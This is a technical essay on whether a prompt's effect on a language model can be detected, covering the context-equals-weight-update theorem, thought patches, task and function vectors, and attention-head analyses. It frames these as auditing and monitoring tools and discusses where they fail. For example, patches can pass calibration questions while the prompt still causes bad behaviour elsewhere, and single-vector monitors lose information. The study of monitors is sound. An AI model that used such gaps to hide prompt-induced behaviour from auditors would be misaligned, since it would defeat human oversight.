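A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors that the system places before the user's text, where token vectors would normally go. Developers find these vectors by training, as they would weights, but the vectors don't have to correspond to any words. The main weights stay fixed, so the soft prompt acts as context even though it is a product of training. An auditor could study the vectors, but would have to know they existed.

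Other methods convert text into weights. *Context Parametrization with Compositional Adapters* (2025) proposes encoding contextual information in adapter weights instead of supplying it in a long prompt. Once the information is in an adapter, weight analysis can apply to it. According to the paper, sensitive information used in training may be recoverable from the adapters. That would be a privacy risk, but it would also let an auditor recover the information.

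Test-time training goes further and violates the third premise. Some of the model's weights, often called fast weights, change while it reads. In a simplified form, the model processes one chunk of text, measures its errors in predicting each next token, and adjusts the fast weights W to reduce them:

W_new = W_old − η × gradient of the prediction error

The gradient gives how the error changes with each weight, and η sets the step size. The model then processes the next chunk with W_new, so information from the earlier text can reach later tokens through weights as well as stored keys and values.

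Published systems apply this idea in different ways. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) calculates all the gradients for a chunk using the weights from the start of that chunk, so the calculations can run in parallel during training. Its models, which have up to 1.3 billion weights, were more than 90% accurate at finding a password hidden in a text eight times as long as their training texts. This suggests that such a system can retain specific details from its context, not just the general topic. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) instead uses a formula to write information from the prompt into fast weights before the model begins its answer.

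The main attraction is speed. In the system from *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, the time per new token does not grow with context length, and at 128,000 tokens the system was 2.7 times as fast as a model with full attention. If developers adopt such systems for long conversations, weight analysis could start to provide evidence about individual sessions.

That evidence would still be hard to interpret. The fast weights would change during a harmless conversation too, so a different checksum would only show that the model had read something. An auditor could calculate the main directions of the change, as WeightWatch does for fine-tuning, but a single conversation provides much less repetition than hundreds of poisoned training examples, so its effects might be harder to separate. The auditor would also need a copy of the fast weights from the session, because if the system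 discards them at the end, only the original weights will be left to examine.

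## The result that a context is equivalent to a weight update

The case against pure weight analysis depends on the weights staying the same while a context changes the model's behaviour. Dherin and colleagues proved that for almost any context, there is a weight change that would have the same effect on the model's output. This appears to conflict with the case against weight analysis, but it doesn't imply that weight analysis could detect the context, as the details of their short proof show.

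### Deriving the update for one token

In the simplified transformer block considered here, attention passes its output straight to the feed-forward layer, whose first weight matrix is W. Dherin and colleagues write vectors as columns, so a matrix comes before the vector it multiplies.

Suppose the model is processing a token x. Without the context, attention outputs a vector a for this token. With the context, it outputs a + δA, so δA is the change that the context makes. The feed-forward layer then computes

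W(a + δA) = Wa + W δA

Now remove the context, so that attention outputs a again, and look for a change ΔW that restores the lost term:

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + W δA

Subtracting Wa from both sides leaves the condition ΔW a = W δA. Many matrices meet it. Dherin and colleagues choose the one with the smallest Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

ΔW = (W δA) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

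Here aᵀ is the vector a written as a row, and ‖a‖² is its squared length. Multiplying ΔW by a gives (W δA)(aᵀa) / ‖a‖². Since aᵀa equals ‖a‖², this is W δA, as required. Any other solution is ΔW plus a matrix N for which Na = 0. The squared norm of the sum is ‖ΔW‖² + ‖N‖², so any other solution is a larger update.

The rest of the block receives the same numbers as before, so it produces the same output. The only condition is that a is not zero. ΔW has rank one, meaning it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

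The derivation doesn't depend on how attention works. Dherin and colleagues point out that the result also holds for other layers that can take a context, for any prompt, and for any weights, including the random weights a model has before training. Prompts therefore have equivalent weight updates even in an untrained model, which can't learn a task from examples in its prompt, so the existence of such an update isn't evidence that a model has learned anything.

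### A worked example

Let W be the matrix [[2, 0], [0, 3]], which doubles the first number of a vector and triples the second. Suppose that without the context, attention outputs a = (1, 0) for the current token, and that the context adds δA = (0, 1) to this output.

- With the context, the layer computes W(1, 1) = (2, 3).
- Without it, the layer computes W(1, 0) = (2, 0).

To get the update, first calculate W δA = (0, 3). Multiplying this column by the row (1, 0), and dividing by ‖a‖² = 1, gives

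ΔW = [[0, 0], [3, 0]]

The patched matrix is [[2, 0], [3, 3]]. Multiplied by (1, 0), it gives (2, 3), so the patch replaces the context exactly. Any patch of the form [[0, s], [3, t]] would also work, and the formula gives the smallest one, where s and t are zero.

Now suppose the model moves on to another token, for which a = (0, 1) and δA = (1, 0). Attention with the context again outputs (1, 1), so the correct result is again (2, 3). The patched matrix gives

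[[2, 0], [3, 3]] (0, 1) = (0, 3)

The original matrix would have given the same result without any patch. The patch only affects the part of a vector that lies along the old a, and the new a is at right angles to the old one. This token needs its own patch, [[0, 2], [0, 0]]. The theorem therefore applies to one token at a time and does not provide a single set of new weights that could replace the context throughout a response.

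### From one block to a language model

In a real transformer, the change δA also reaches the block's output directly, because the block adds attention's output to the residual stream. Patching W does not account for this, so Dherin and colleagues also add δA to a bias, a vector that the feed-forward layer adds to its result. For a model with several blocks, they patch the first block so that its output for the token without the context matches its output with the context. The second block then receives the correct vector for that token, and they patch it and each later block in the same way.

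They checked this on a 10-block transformer trained to infer linear functions from examples in its context. Across 100 test tasks, the blocks' outputs with the context matched the patched blocks' outputs without it to about 10⁻⁶. The algebra guarantees that the two are equal, so the test mainly shows that rounding errors don't accumulate over ten blocks. It isn't evidence about how the model learns from its examples.

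*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every position in a sequence and to a more accurate version of the standard block, and confirms it on a five-block model. In this version, the patched model receives only the last token, but an update chosen for any earlier token can make it produce the output for that token. The analysis covers only one step of generation.

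Many current language models have no biases in their feed-forward layers, so there is nowhere to add δA. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, solved this for Google's Gemma models by changing a vector m that scales the feed-forward layer's output:

Δm = (change in attention's output) / (feed-forward output before scaling)

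The division applies to each number separately. For models such as Llama, they apply the rank-one formula again, to the last matrix of the feed-forward layer. Their general theorem covers most common designs, and they know of no real model that violates its conditions on the design.

They tested the method on Gemma 3 1B, with a prompt that asked for a one-sentence weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an irritable robot. For every new token, they calculated patches that replaced the prompt and the text generated so far. With 32-bit numbers, the patched model chose the same token as the original every time. With 16-bit numbers, which developers often use, the two agreed on 87.5% of tokens, because the formula for Δm can involve dividing by numbers close to zero. A more stable version of the calculation raised this to 100%. When the two models disagreed, the researchers continued with the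 original model's token so that one error would not affect the rest.

### A gradient-descent form that any sequence can take

Dherin and colleagues also describe what happens as the context grows by one token at a time. Each additional token changes the equivalent weights slightly, from W₀ to W₁, then W₂, and so on. They show that every step has the form of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks:

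Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ − h × gradient of Lᵢ at Wᵢ

Here h is the step size, 1/‖a‖², and Lᵢ is the loss that the step reduces. Although the formula resembles a model training itself on its prompt, Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that its form follows algebraically from adding one update after another, and that any sequence of additions can be rewritten this way.

For example, suppose a weight w moves arbitrarily from 5 to 8 and then to 2. If the step size is 1 and the first loss is −3w, the gradient is −3, so gradient descent adds 3. If the next loss is 6w, gradient descent subtracts 6. The sequence now counts as gradient descent, but only because someone chose each loss to fit a step that had already happened. In ordinary training, the loss measures the model's errors, and the developer chooses it in advance.

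In the theorem, the gradient at each step measures how much the next token changes attention's output. Dherin and colleagues also give some evidence that the updates can be useful for a task. In a one-block model trained on linear regression, the implicit updates and ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples reduced the error in similar ways, and the two updates pointed in similar directions. It's not clear that this would hold for a language model following instructions or adopting a persona, where there may be no correct answers to train on.

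### Earlier claims that in-context learning is gradient descent

In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues gave a more specific reason to connect the two. They showed that attention without softmax can perform a step of gradient descent on a regression problem. Suppose the context contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the model has to predict the number that goes with 3. Start with the formula y = wx and w = 0. If the loss is half the squared error, one gradient step of size 0.2 gives

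w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2

and the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6. Attention can get there without calculating w, by using the first number of each pair as a key, the second as a value, and 3 as the query:

0.2 × [(1 × 3) × 2 + (2 × 3) × 4] = 6

The two calculations multiply and add the same numbers in a different order. However, w belongs to a small regression model that exists only in the activations, and the transformer's own weights have not changed.

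*Context Collapse* (2026) describes an extension of this idea by Ahn and colleagues, in which an optimally trained layer of this kind performs one step of gradient descent, with a different step size in each direction, and each further layer can perform another step. *Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) proves an equivalence for ordinary softmax attention, but the gradient step applies to a separate "dual model" constructed for the proof.

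These results show what a transformer can do with suitable weights. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) argue in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* that they don't show that language models trained on ordinary text do the same. Much of the earlier evidence came from models trained specifically to solve regression problems from examples. The weights that von Oswald and colleagues constructed also look unlike those of a language model. At the vector length of LLaMA-7B, their construction would set more than 99.99% of the entries in the query and key matrices to zero, while the real matrices have far fewer values near zero. The objection about zeros is not decisive, because a change of coordinates could fill them in without changing what the layer computes.

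Their argument about the order of examples is stronger because it concerns behaviour. Standard gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. If in-context learning were the same algorithm, its results would not depend on order either. But when Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight news-classification examples in ten different orders, its predictions varied more than those of models fine-tuned with methods that process examples one after another, whose results can also depend on order.

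Shen and colleagues also compared the ten most likely next tokens after in-context learning and after fine-tuning on the same examples. These lists overlapped less than the lists from two orderings of the same prompt. However, the lists from most pairs of models fine-tuned with different settings also overlapped little. The low overlap may therefore reflect the variability of fine-tuning more than a difference in mechanism.

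Dai and colleagues had earlier made the bolder claim that in-context learning in ordinary language models works like fine-tuning the whole model. They based it partly on the similarity between the changes that the two methods make inside a model. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) found serious problems with how that similarity was measured. They showed that, on one measure, two unrelated random changes could score 0.25 for similarity because of how the original calculation rescaled the vectors.

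Deutch and colleagues corrected this and added a comparison with an untrained model that had random weights. On a scale where 1 means the two changes point in the same direction, the trained model's scores for attention outputs ranged from 0.04 to 0.17 across five datasets, and the untrained model's ranged from 0.04 to 0.18. They conclude that untrained models do at least as well as trained ones, but this is less clear for their second measure, which compares changes in how attention is distributed. The trained model scored higher on that measure for three of the five datasets, in one case by 0.31 to 0.05.

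Deutch and colleagues also noted that when a model processes examples in its context, what happens in each layer depends only on earlier layers, whereas fine-tuning adjusts each layer using gradients that also come from later layers. When they fine-tuned each layer using only the information available at that layer, the average similarity of the attention outputs rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

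Together, these criticisms make it unlikely that in-context learning is simply a form of fine-tuning. A language model may instead run some other learning algorithm in its activations, or it may use the examples to infer which familiar task it faces, as Xie and colleagues have proposed. Dherin and colleagues' theorem would be true in either case, so it can't be used to decide between them.

### Whether weight tools could read the updates

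An investigator could in principle calculate the implicit updates for a suspicious conversation and give them to a tool that analyses weight differences, since each ΔW is an ordinary matrix. But the investigator would first need a and δA, and getting them means running the model on the conversation and recording its activations. Goldwaser and colleagues' algorithm likewise runs the original model on the full context and saves the output of every block before calculating the patches that reproduce those outputs. The investigator therefore already knows what the model does with the context before they have a patch.

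The patch also contains less information than its size suggests. It is a rank-one matrix, so the singular value decomposition that WeightWatch uses would find only one component. The input direction of that component is a, the activation without the context, and the output direction is W δA, the change in activation after multiplication by W. The investigator used these two vectors to build the patch, so the decomposition would only return measurements of activations that the investigator already had.

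For a 500-token answer from a 10-block model, an analyst would have 5,000 versions of ΔW to examine, plus the corrections for the residual stream. Fine-tuning adds up the effects of all its examples in one weight difference, but the implicit updates stay separate unless someone combines them.

The location of the patches can also be misleading. Goldwaser and colleagues note that one could theoretically put the entire effect of the context into the final layer, although this causes practical problems. They spread the patches over all the layers, partly to keep each one small. An investigator who found a large patch in the eighth layer could not conclude that the model had stored the prompt there, since another valid set of patches might put the prompt's effect elsewhere.

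Implicit updates could still help with monitoring. Dherin and colleagues suggest that tracking them during generation might give early warning of hallucinations, but they have not tested this. An update's size alone would be a poor signal, because a long, harmless document can change attention's output greatly. A monitor would have to learn which updates accompany bad behaviour, like any other activation-based monitor.

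Unless someone calculates the implicit updates, a weight tool has nothing to read, because they never appear in the model's weights file.

### Thought patches

A single patch that worked for every token would be more useful. It would let a developer remove a long prompt and keep its effect, and it would give an auditor one weight difference to study. For attention without softmax, part of this is simple. The context's contribution for a token with query q is

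δA = (Σ vⱼkⱼᵀ) q

where kⱼ and vⱼ are the keys and values of the tokens in the context. The matrix in brackets is the same for every query, so a system could calculate it once and store it. Even here, *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers* (2024) finds that changing the attention layer's existing weights is not enough, and adds new bias terms to hold the information. With softmax, the share that each earlier token receives depends on all the other scores, so there is generally no fixed matrix of this kind.

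Dherin and colleagues therefore use an approximation, which they call a thought patch. They calculate the exact patches for a set of calibration tokens, then find the one matrix M that comes closest to all of them, measured by the total squared error. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, give the solution:

M = (Σ W δᵢ aᵢᵀ) Z⁻¹, where Z = Σ aᵢ aᵢᵀ

Here δᵢ is the change that the context makes for calibration token i. The formula requires Z to be invertible, which it is if the vectors aᵢ span the space.

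A single matrix, M = [[0, 2], [3, 0]], works for both tokens from the worked example. If we add a third token with a = (1, 1) that the context doesn't affect, so that δA = (0, 0), no matrix works for all three. The third token's a is the sum of the other two, so any matrix that adds (0, 3) for the first token and (2, 0) for the second must add (2, 3) for the third, where it should add nothing. The table shows the results of three patches. The correct output for every token is (2, 3).

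| Token | Patch for token 1 | Patch fitted to tokens 1 and 2 | Patch fitted to all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: a = (1, 0) | (2, 3) | (2, 3) | (1.33, 2) |
| 2: a = (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (2, 3) | (1.33, 2) |
| 3: a = (1, 1) | (2, 6) | (4, 6) | (2.67, 4) |

The patch fitted to two tokens is exactly right for both but gives twice the correct output on the third. Fitting the patch to all three makes it wrong on every token, but each error is smaller than the first patch's error on the third. Vectors in a real model are much longer, so one matrix can fit many more tokens exactly, which makes a perfect score on the calibration tokens easier to achieve and less informative.

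Dherin and colleagues saw this effect in a one-block regression model. With few calibration queries, the thought patch worked much better on those queries than on new ones. The gap narrowed as they increased the number of calibration queries towards 100.

### How well thought patches work in a language model

Mazzawi and colleagues tried the method on Gemma 3 1B. For each task, they ran the model on a few examples with and without the instruction, then adjusted the weights layer by layer to reduce the difference in attention output. They also calculated a thought vector, the average change in activations, which resembles the task vectors and steering vectors other researchers use to influence models. The table compares the original model with the instruction to the patched model without it.

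| Task | With the instruction | With the patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding or multiplying three single-digit numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translating single French words | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translating single Spanish words | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Naming a country's capital, or the reverse | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Toxic sentences remaining after a request to detoxify them | 6.7% | 6.2% |

The translation scores measure similarity of meaning, so they are a looser test than the exact matches required for capitals. Before detoxification, about 90.5% of the sentences were toxic. The patch removed about as much toxicity as the instruction did, but the score for how well the new sentences matched reference versions fell from 68.1 to 62.2. For arithmetic, Mazzawi and colleagues tested the patch after each of ten steps and reported the best result, which could make the patch look slightly more reliable than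 it is.

The patches worked well for specifying what kind of task to do, when the model could already do it. Capitals are a partial exception, because Gemma gave far fewer correct answers with the patch than with the instruction, even though its knowledge of capitals was presumably the same in both cases.

Mazzawi and colleagues also tested whether a patch could hold new information. They put an invented dictionary of keys and values in the context, made a patch from it, and asked the patched model to look up entries. For a dictionary with 32 entries, accuracy was 91% when the test questions had the same wording as those used to make the patch. Accuracy fell sharply when the wording changed, for instance from a sentence to complete to a direct question.

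| Entries in the dictionary | Same wording | Different wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 99% | 79.1% |
| 16 | 98% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 91% | 42.7% |

Mazzawi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, and suggest that better regularisation, which penalises large or overly specific changes, might help. A patch can reproduce a prompt's effect on one set of questions but lose more than half of it on others, so even if an auditor finds that the patched model behaves well, the original prompt could still cause bad behaviour on a question that the calibration examples didn't cover.

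### Training a context into the weights

Developers can also put a context into a model's weights by training. In context distillation, the original model answers a range of questions with the context in its prompt. A copy of the model then learns to give the same answers without it. In the notation used earlier, training looks for a Δθ that makes

f(θ + Δθ, question) ≈ f(θ, context + question)

for as many questions as possible. Thought patching has the same aim, but it matches activations inside the model and calculates each change directly, whereas distillation usually matches the final probabilities and takes many small training steps. Some systems avoid a separate round of training for each document by using a second network that reads the document and outputs an adapter for the main model.

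If a developer distilled a harmful system prompt into a model before release, comparing the model's weights with the base model's might reveal it. But distillation can't help an auditor find an in-context change that nobody has identified, because someone has to choose the context to distil.

Training can also preserve less of a context's effect than people might expect. On Lampinen and colleagues' reversed questions, for example, plain fine-tuning lost an ability that the context had provided. Shen and colleagues found that LLaMA-7B needed far more examples for fine-tuning than for in-context learning. On news classification, its accuracy was 42% after fine-tuning on 8 examples and 69% after 512, roughly the same as in-context learning achieved with only a few.

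These experiments trained models on the material itself. Distillation trains on the answers a model gives when it has the material in its context, so it could preserve more of the context's effect, particularly if the training questions include reversals and varied wording. The dictionary tests suggest this variety is important. A distilled model that matches the original on its training questions may still behave differently on the unusual questions that matter most in an audit.

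### Different representations behind similar answers

Even when fine-tuning and in-context learning produce similar answers, the model can process the inputs quite differently. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) taught Llama 3 8B to sort pairs of whole numbers below 100 into two classes with invented names, "Baz" and "Rud", based on which side of a straight line each pair fell. They gave the model the same examples either in its context or as fine-tuning data, up to 200 per class, and tested it on all 10,000 possible pairs. Accuracy was similar for both methods and improved at similar speeds.

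Confavreux and colleagues then compared the model's activations for different inputs. The early layers looked much the same after either method. By the middle layers of the fine-tuned model, the activations had collapsed into two groups, one for each class, that pointed in opposite directions. When the examples were in its context instead, the model kept more detailed information about the individual inputs in every layer. It also represented the pairs that appeared in its prompt as similar to one another, even when they belonged to different classes.

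The collapse also occurred when the researchers trained only a small adapter. It was weaker, but the activations still looked more like those from full fine-tuning than those from in-context learning. The researchers saw the same contrast in Qwen3 8B.

The two methods also led to different mistakes. With few examples in its context, the model tended to separate the classes by which of the two numbers was larger, a comparison it had probably seen often in its original training. If the examples alternated strictly between the two classes, the model continued the pattern and gave every new pair the same class, whatever the numbers were. Confavreux and colleagues think these mistakes are more consistent with a model that uses its original training to infer the task than with one that literally performs gradient descent.

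The experiments used simple classification tasks and medium-sized models, and they did not show that the differences in representation caused the differences in behaviour. The findings are compatible with the theorem because fine-tuning applies one weight change to every input, whereas the update equivalent to a context can be different for each token, so there is no reason to expect the same activations. An investigator who learns to recognise a behaviour in a fine-tuned model can't assume that it will look the same inside a model that picked it up from a prompt.

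## Finding the effect of a prompt in a model's activations

To find out what a prompt has done inside a model, an investigator has to examine the activations while the prompt is in the context. The usual first step is to run the model on the same question with and without the prompt and take the difference between the two sets of activations.

### Subtracting one run from another

Let h(c, q) be the activation at some layer for the last token of question q when context c comes first. The effect of the context at that point is

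δ = h(c, q) − h(q)

The difference depends on the question too. If a prompt tells the model to talk like a pirate, δ for a question about tax will probably contain something about pirates in general and something about that particular question. Averaging over many questions helps to separate the two. Suppose δ is (2, 1) for one question and (2, −1) for another. The average is (2, 0), which keeps what the differences share and drops the rest. Mazzawi and colleagues, who subtract attention outputs, show that the average is the single vector with the smallest total squared error from the separate differences. But averaging can also hide an effect. If a prompt made a model harsher about one group of people and kinder about another, the two changes might almost cancel out in the average.

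Removing a prompt also shortens the text, shifts the position of every later token and removes the prompt's topic, and δ includes all these effects. Replacing the prompt with a harmless one of similar length and format gives a cleaner comparison. Even then, a difference in activations may not cause the change in behaviour, as Liu and colleagues found with their direction in gpt-oss-20b.

Subtraction can reveal an effect that nobody predicted, but the analyst has to decide which text to remove. That is easy for a system prompt but hard for a conversation that has drifted over a hundred messages. Removing passages one at a time can also fail, because several passages may each be enough to produce the change. This seems to have happened when Geng and colleagues hid parts of the text Grok 4 had read.

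### Task vectors

If a vector carries the effect of a prompt, inserting it into a run without the prompt should reproduce that effect. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tried this with prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", to which the right answer is "Yellow". Their procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on the same examples with a dummy question: "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →".
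2. Save the activation of the last arrow after layer L. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on "Corn →" alone, overwrite the arrow's activation after layer L with the task vector, and let the remaining layers finish the calculation.

The dummy question keeps information about corn out of the vector. In the final run, the examples are not in the model's context, so any information it has about the task must come from the vector.

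Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks, including translation, plurals and capital cities, on seven open models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights. They chose L by trying different layers on separate data, and a layer near the middle worked best. With the task vector, the models kept around 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with the examples, compared with 10 to 20% with neither.

This shows that the vector is enough to trigger the task, but a model that can see the examples might not rely on it. Hendel and colleagues therefore left the examples for one task in the context and inserted the vector for another. Given examples of picking the last item in a list, the model normally picked the last item 95% of the time. After they inserted the vector for picking the first item, it picked the first item 78% of the time. The later layers evidently relied much more on the vector than on the examples.

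They also tried to read the vectors by multiplying them by the model's final matrix, as if they came from the last layer. This technique, called the logit lens, scores every token in the vocabulary. For translation from French, the ten highest-scoring tokens included "English", which had not appeared in the prompt, but also "Mason", "gram" and "Santi", so an analyst who didn't already know the task might not have guessed it.

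All the tasks had one-token answers, and Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that more complex tasks may need more than one vector. They also don't explain how the model builds the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt, but describes the mechanism as poorly understood. An analyst can extract the vector without knowing the task, but needs to know the right answers to check it. According to *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), a model has formed a task vector if, with the vector inserted, it performs about as well as it does with the examples and better than it does without them.

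### Function vectors

Around the same time, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the effect of examples to particular attention heads. In a simpler first experiment, they averaged the last token's activation at layer 12 of GPT-J over many prompts with pairs of opposites. They then added this average at the same layer while the model processed a single new word, and GPT-J produced the word's opposite 24.3% of the time.

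To improve on this, they looked for the heads responsible. For each head, they first averaged its output at the last token over many prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that "hot" might go with "small" and "big" with "cold", and the examples no longer showed a consistent task. While the model processed a shuffled prompt, they replaced the output of one head with its average from the intact prompts and measured

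effect of the head = P(correct answer, with the replacement) − P(correct answer, without it)

If the replacement raises the probability of "dark" as the opposite of "light" from 10% to 25%, the effect is 0.15. Todd and colleagues averaged this effect over many prompts and tasks, then kept the ten of GPT-J's 448 heads with the largest averages. For larger models, they kept up to 100 heads. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task.

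The vector was tested by adding it to the last token's activation about a third of the way through the model. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks.

| Model and addition | Shuffled examples | No examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J, nothing added | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J, average activation | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J, function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 70B, nothing added | 52.3% | 8.2% |
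| Llama 2 70B, function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only questions the model answered correctly when given ten good examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector can restore. On 34 other tasks without examples, accuracy was lower, at 46.1% for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama.

The vectors also worked in text unlike the original prompts. When GPT-J completed the sentence "When I think of the word [test word], it usually means", it gave the test word's opposite 0.3% of the time. Adding the function vector for opposites raised this to 67.7%. Adding the vector in the late layers had much less effect, which suggests that it triggers later calculations rather than containing the answer itself. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) applies the same method to relations between objects in images.

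Function vectors are poorly suited to finding an unknown change, because extracting one requires a set of prompts for one task, altered versions that no longer demonstrate the task, and the correct answers. Someone who suspected that a prompt had induced a certain persona could assemble these, but a persona affects many kinds of answer, whereas Todd and colleagues mostly used tasks with short answers that were easy to check.

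### Compressing a whole prompt into one vector

A prompt can contain much more than a simple task. Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, tested how much of a written instruction fits into a single vector. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on the instruction and took the activation hᵢ of every token at layer 12. A small network gave each one a weight wᵢ, and the compressed prompt was

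v = Σ wᵢ hᵢ

They then gave the model a placeholder token followed by the question, and replaced the placeholder's activation at layer 2 with v. They trained the small network on eight types of task, such as naming capitals and currency codes, and kept three others for testing: French-to-English translation, chemical elements and addition of pairs of numbers.

| What the model received | New instructions for the trained task types | New task types |
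| --- | --- | --- |
| Placeholder only | 34.0% | 18.5% |
| Compressed prompt | 85.4% | 63.0% |
| Full prompt | 86.9% | 95.0% |

The vector did almost as well as the full instruction on familiar types of task, but accuracy was 32 points lower on new types. A larger compression network did worse on both (70.6% and 43.9%), apparently because it had overfitted to its training data.

In another test, Ardoin and colleagues compressed each science question into one vector and gave the model only that vector and the four possible answers. The model chose the right answer for 77% of new questions, compared with about 25% for guessing. One vector can therefore carry some specific content as well as the type of task. The network gave more weight to names and keywords than to words such as "the".

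These results suggest caution about any monitor that summarises a conversation in one vector. A summary that works for familiar prompts may lose a lot of information from an unfamiliar one, and the method can't identify what was lost. The system prompts and conversations that affect behaviour most are also much longer than one-sentence instructions.

### The attention heads that carry information forward

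All of these vectors depend on the attention heads that carry information from the prompt to later tokens. The best-understood case is the induction head. Suppose a text mentions "Daphne Barrington" and later contains "Daphne" again. Two heads in different layers can work together to predict "Barrington":

1. In an earlier layer, a head at "Barrington" attends to the token just before it and adds information to the effect that "Daphne" came before.
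2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Daphne" has a query that matches this information. It attends to "Barrington" and copies it to the output.

Researchers can test a head for this behaviour by giving the model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of it. In the second copy, an induction head attends to the token that came after the current one in the first copy. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads are probably the main mechanism of in-context learning.

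Simple copying can't explain the "Yellow" in the corn example, because "Yellow" is not in the prompt. The heads that Todd and colleagues identified attend mostly to the answers in the examples, as induction heads would. But some of them did not behave like induction heads on other texts with repeated tokens, so the two groups overlap only partly.

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version of induction that works on abstract patterns. For example, after the groups "red, cup, red" and "tree, nine, tree", the sequence "lamp, fish" should continue with "lamp". The model can't find this answer by copying what followed "fish" earlier, because "fish" has not appeared before. The paper reports evidence for three kinds of head that could together solve such a problem. Symbol abstraction heads represent each word by its role in the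 pattern, such as "first item". Symbolic induction heads predict which role comes next, and retrieval heads find the word with that role in the current group. The paper identifies these heads with the same kind of replacement test that Todd and colleagues used, so the pattern had to be known in advance.

Attribution graphs are less dependent on a known task. They split a model's activations into features and map the connections through which features of the prompt contributed to a particular output. Early versions took the attention shares as given. They could show what information a head had moved, but not why the head had attended to that token. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published an extension that also breaks down the attention scores. A score is the product of a query and a key, so if the activation at one token is a sum of features fₐ and the activation at another is a sum of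 features g_b, the score is a sum over pairs:

score = Σₐ Σ_b (fₐW_Q) · (g_bW_K)

leaving out a constant. For the induction head, the largest term should pair "Daphne" at the current token with "Daphne came before" at the earlier one. Such a graph can reveal an unexpected influence from the prompt. However, it explains one output at a time, so the analyst first needs some reason to choose that output.

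### Departures from a head's average behaviour

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) describes a way to look for context effects that doesn't require a suspect passage or a known task. The method is to run the model on a large collection of text and record, for each attention head, how strongly tokens of one type usually attend to tokens of another and what information the head usually moves. These averages predict what the head would output on a new text if it responded only to which tokens were present. The difference between the head's actual output and this prediction is its mean-field deviation.

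The deviation has two parts. A head may attend to different tokens than usual, or the tokens it attends to may carry different information than usual. In simplified form, if p is the share a token receives, v is its value, and p̄ and v̄ are their averages,

deviation = Σ (p − p̄) v̄ + Σ p (v − v̄)

Suppose a head can attend to two tokens and its values are single numbers. It usually gives them attention shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and their usual values are 1 and 4, so its expected output is 1.3. In a particular text, the shares are 0.2 and 0.8 and the values are 1 and 5, so the actual output is 4.2. Unusual attention accounts for 2.1 of the 2.9 difference, and the unusual value accounts for the other 0.8.

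Adler and colleagues support this interpretation with models saved at different points in training. Early in training, replacing every attention head with its average behaviour hardly changed the prediction error on real text in three models with between 160 million and 12 billion weights. At about the time induction appeared, the averages stopped being an adequate substitute, and the difference in error kept growing.

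In the trained models, prompts that required more information from the context tended to produce larger deviations. Many of the heads that ranked highest by deviation were already known for their role in in-context learning. Function vectors built from the top-ranked heads worked about as well as those from Todd and colleagues' method, and choosing the heads took a single run of the model instead of a separate replacement test for each head.

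This makes mean-field deviation one of the better candidates for detecting a change that nobody suspects. But heads that track position or the text's content also deviate, so a large deviation, like a large implicit update, would be an unreliable sign of such a change by itself.

### Examples as evidence

The methods above locate a prompt's effect but don't predict how much text it takes to change a model's behaviour. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formula for predicting this, and Berczi and colleagues based their account of the Hitler persona on it.

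The formula covers two ways of influencing a model. One is to put N examples of a behaviour in the prompt. The other is steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model runs. Bigelow and colleagues get this vector by subtraction, as the average activation on examples of the behaviour minus the average on examples of its opposite. They multiply it by a number m, which can be negative, to set the strength. The log-odds that the model shows the behaviour are then

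log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the model's tendency before any examples or steering, a is its sensitivity to steering, and γ (gamma) is the strength of the evidence from examples. The exponent allows for diminishing returns. If the nth example adds evidence in proportion to n^(−α), the total after N examples grows roughly as N^(1−α).

Steering adds m times a vector d to the activation v. If the log-odds depend on v through a weighted sum, w·v, steering shifts them by m(w·d), whatever the prompt. In Bayesian terms, steering changes the prior, and examples in the prompt add evidence. This assumes that the direction d represents the same thing in every context, which is not always true in long conversations.

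The behaviour becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero, which happens at

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

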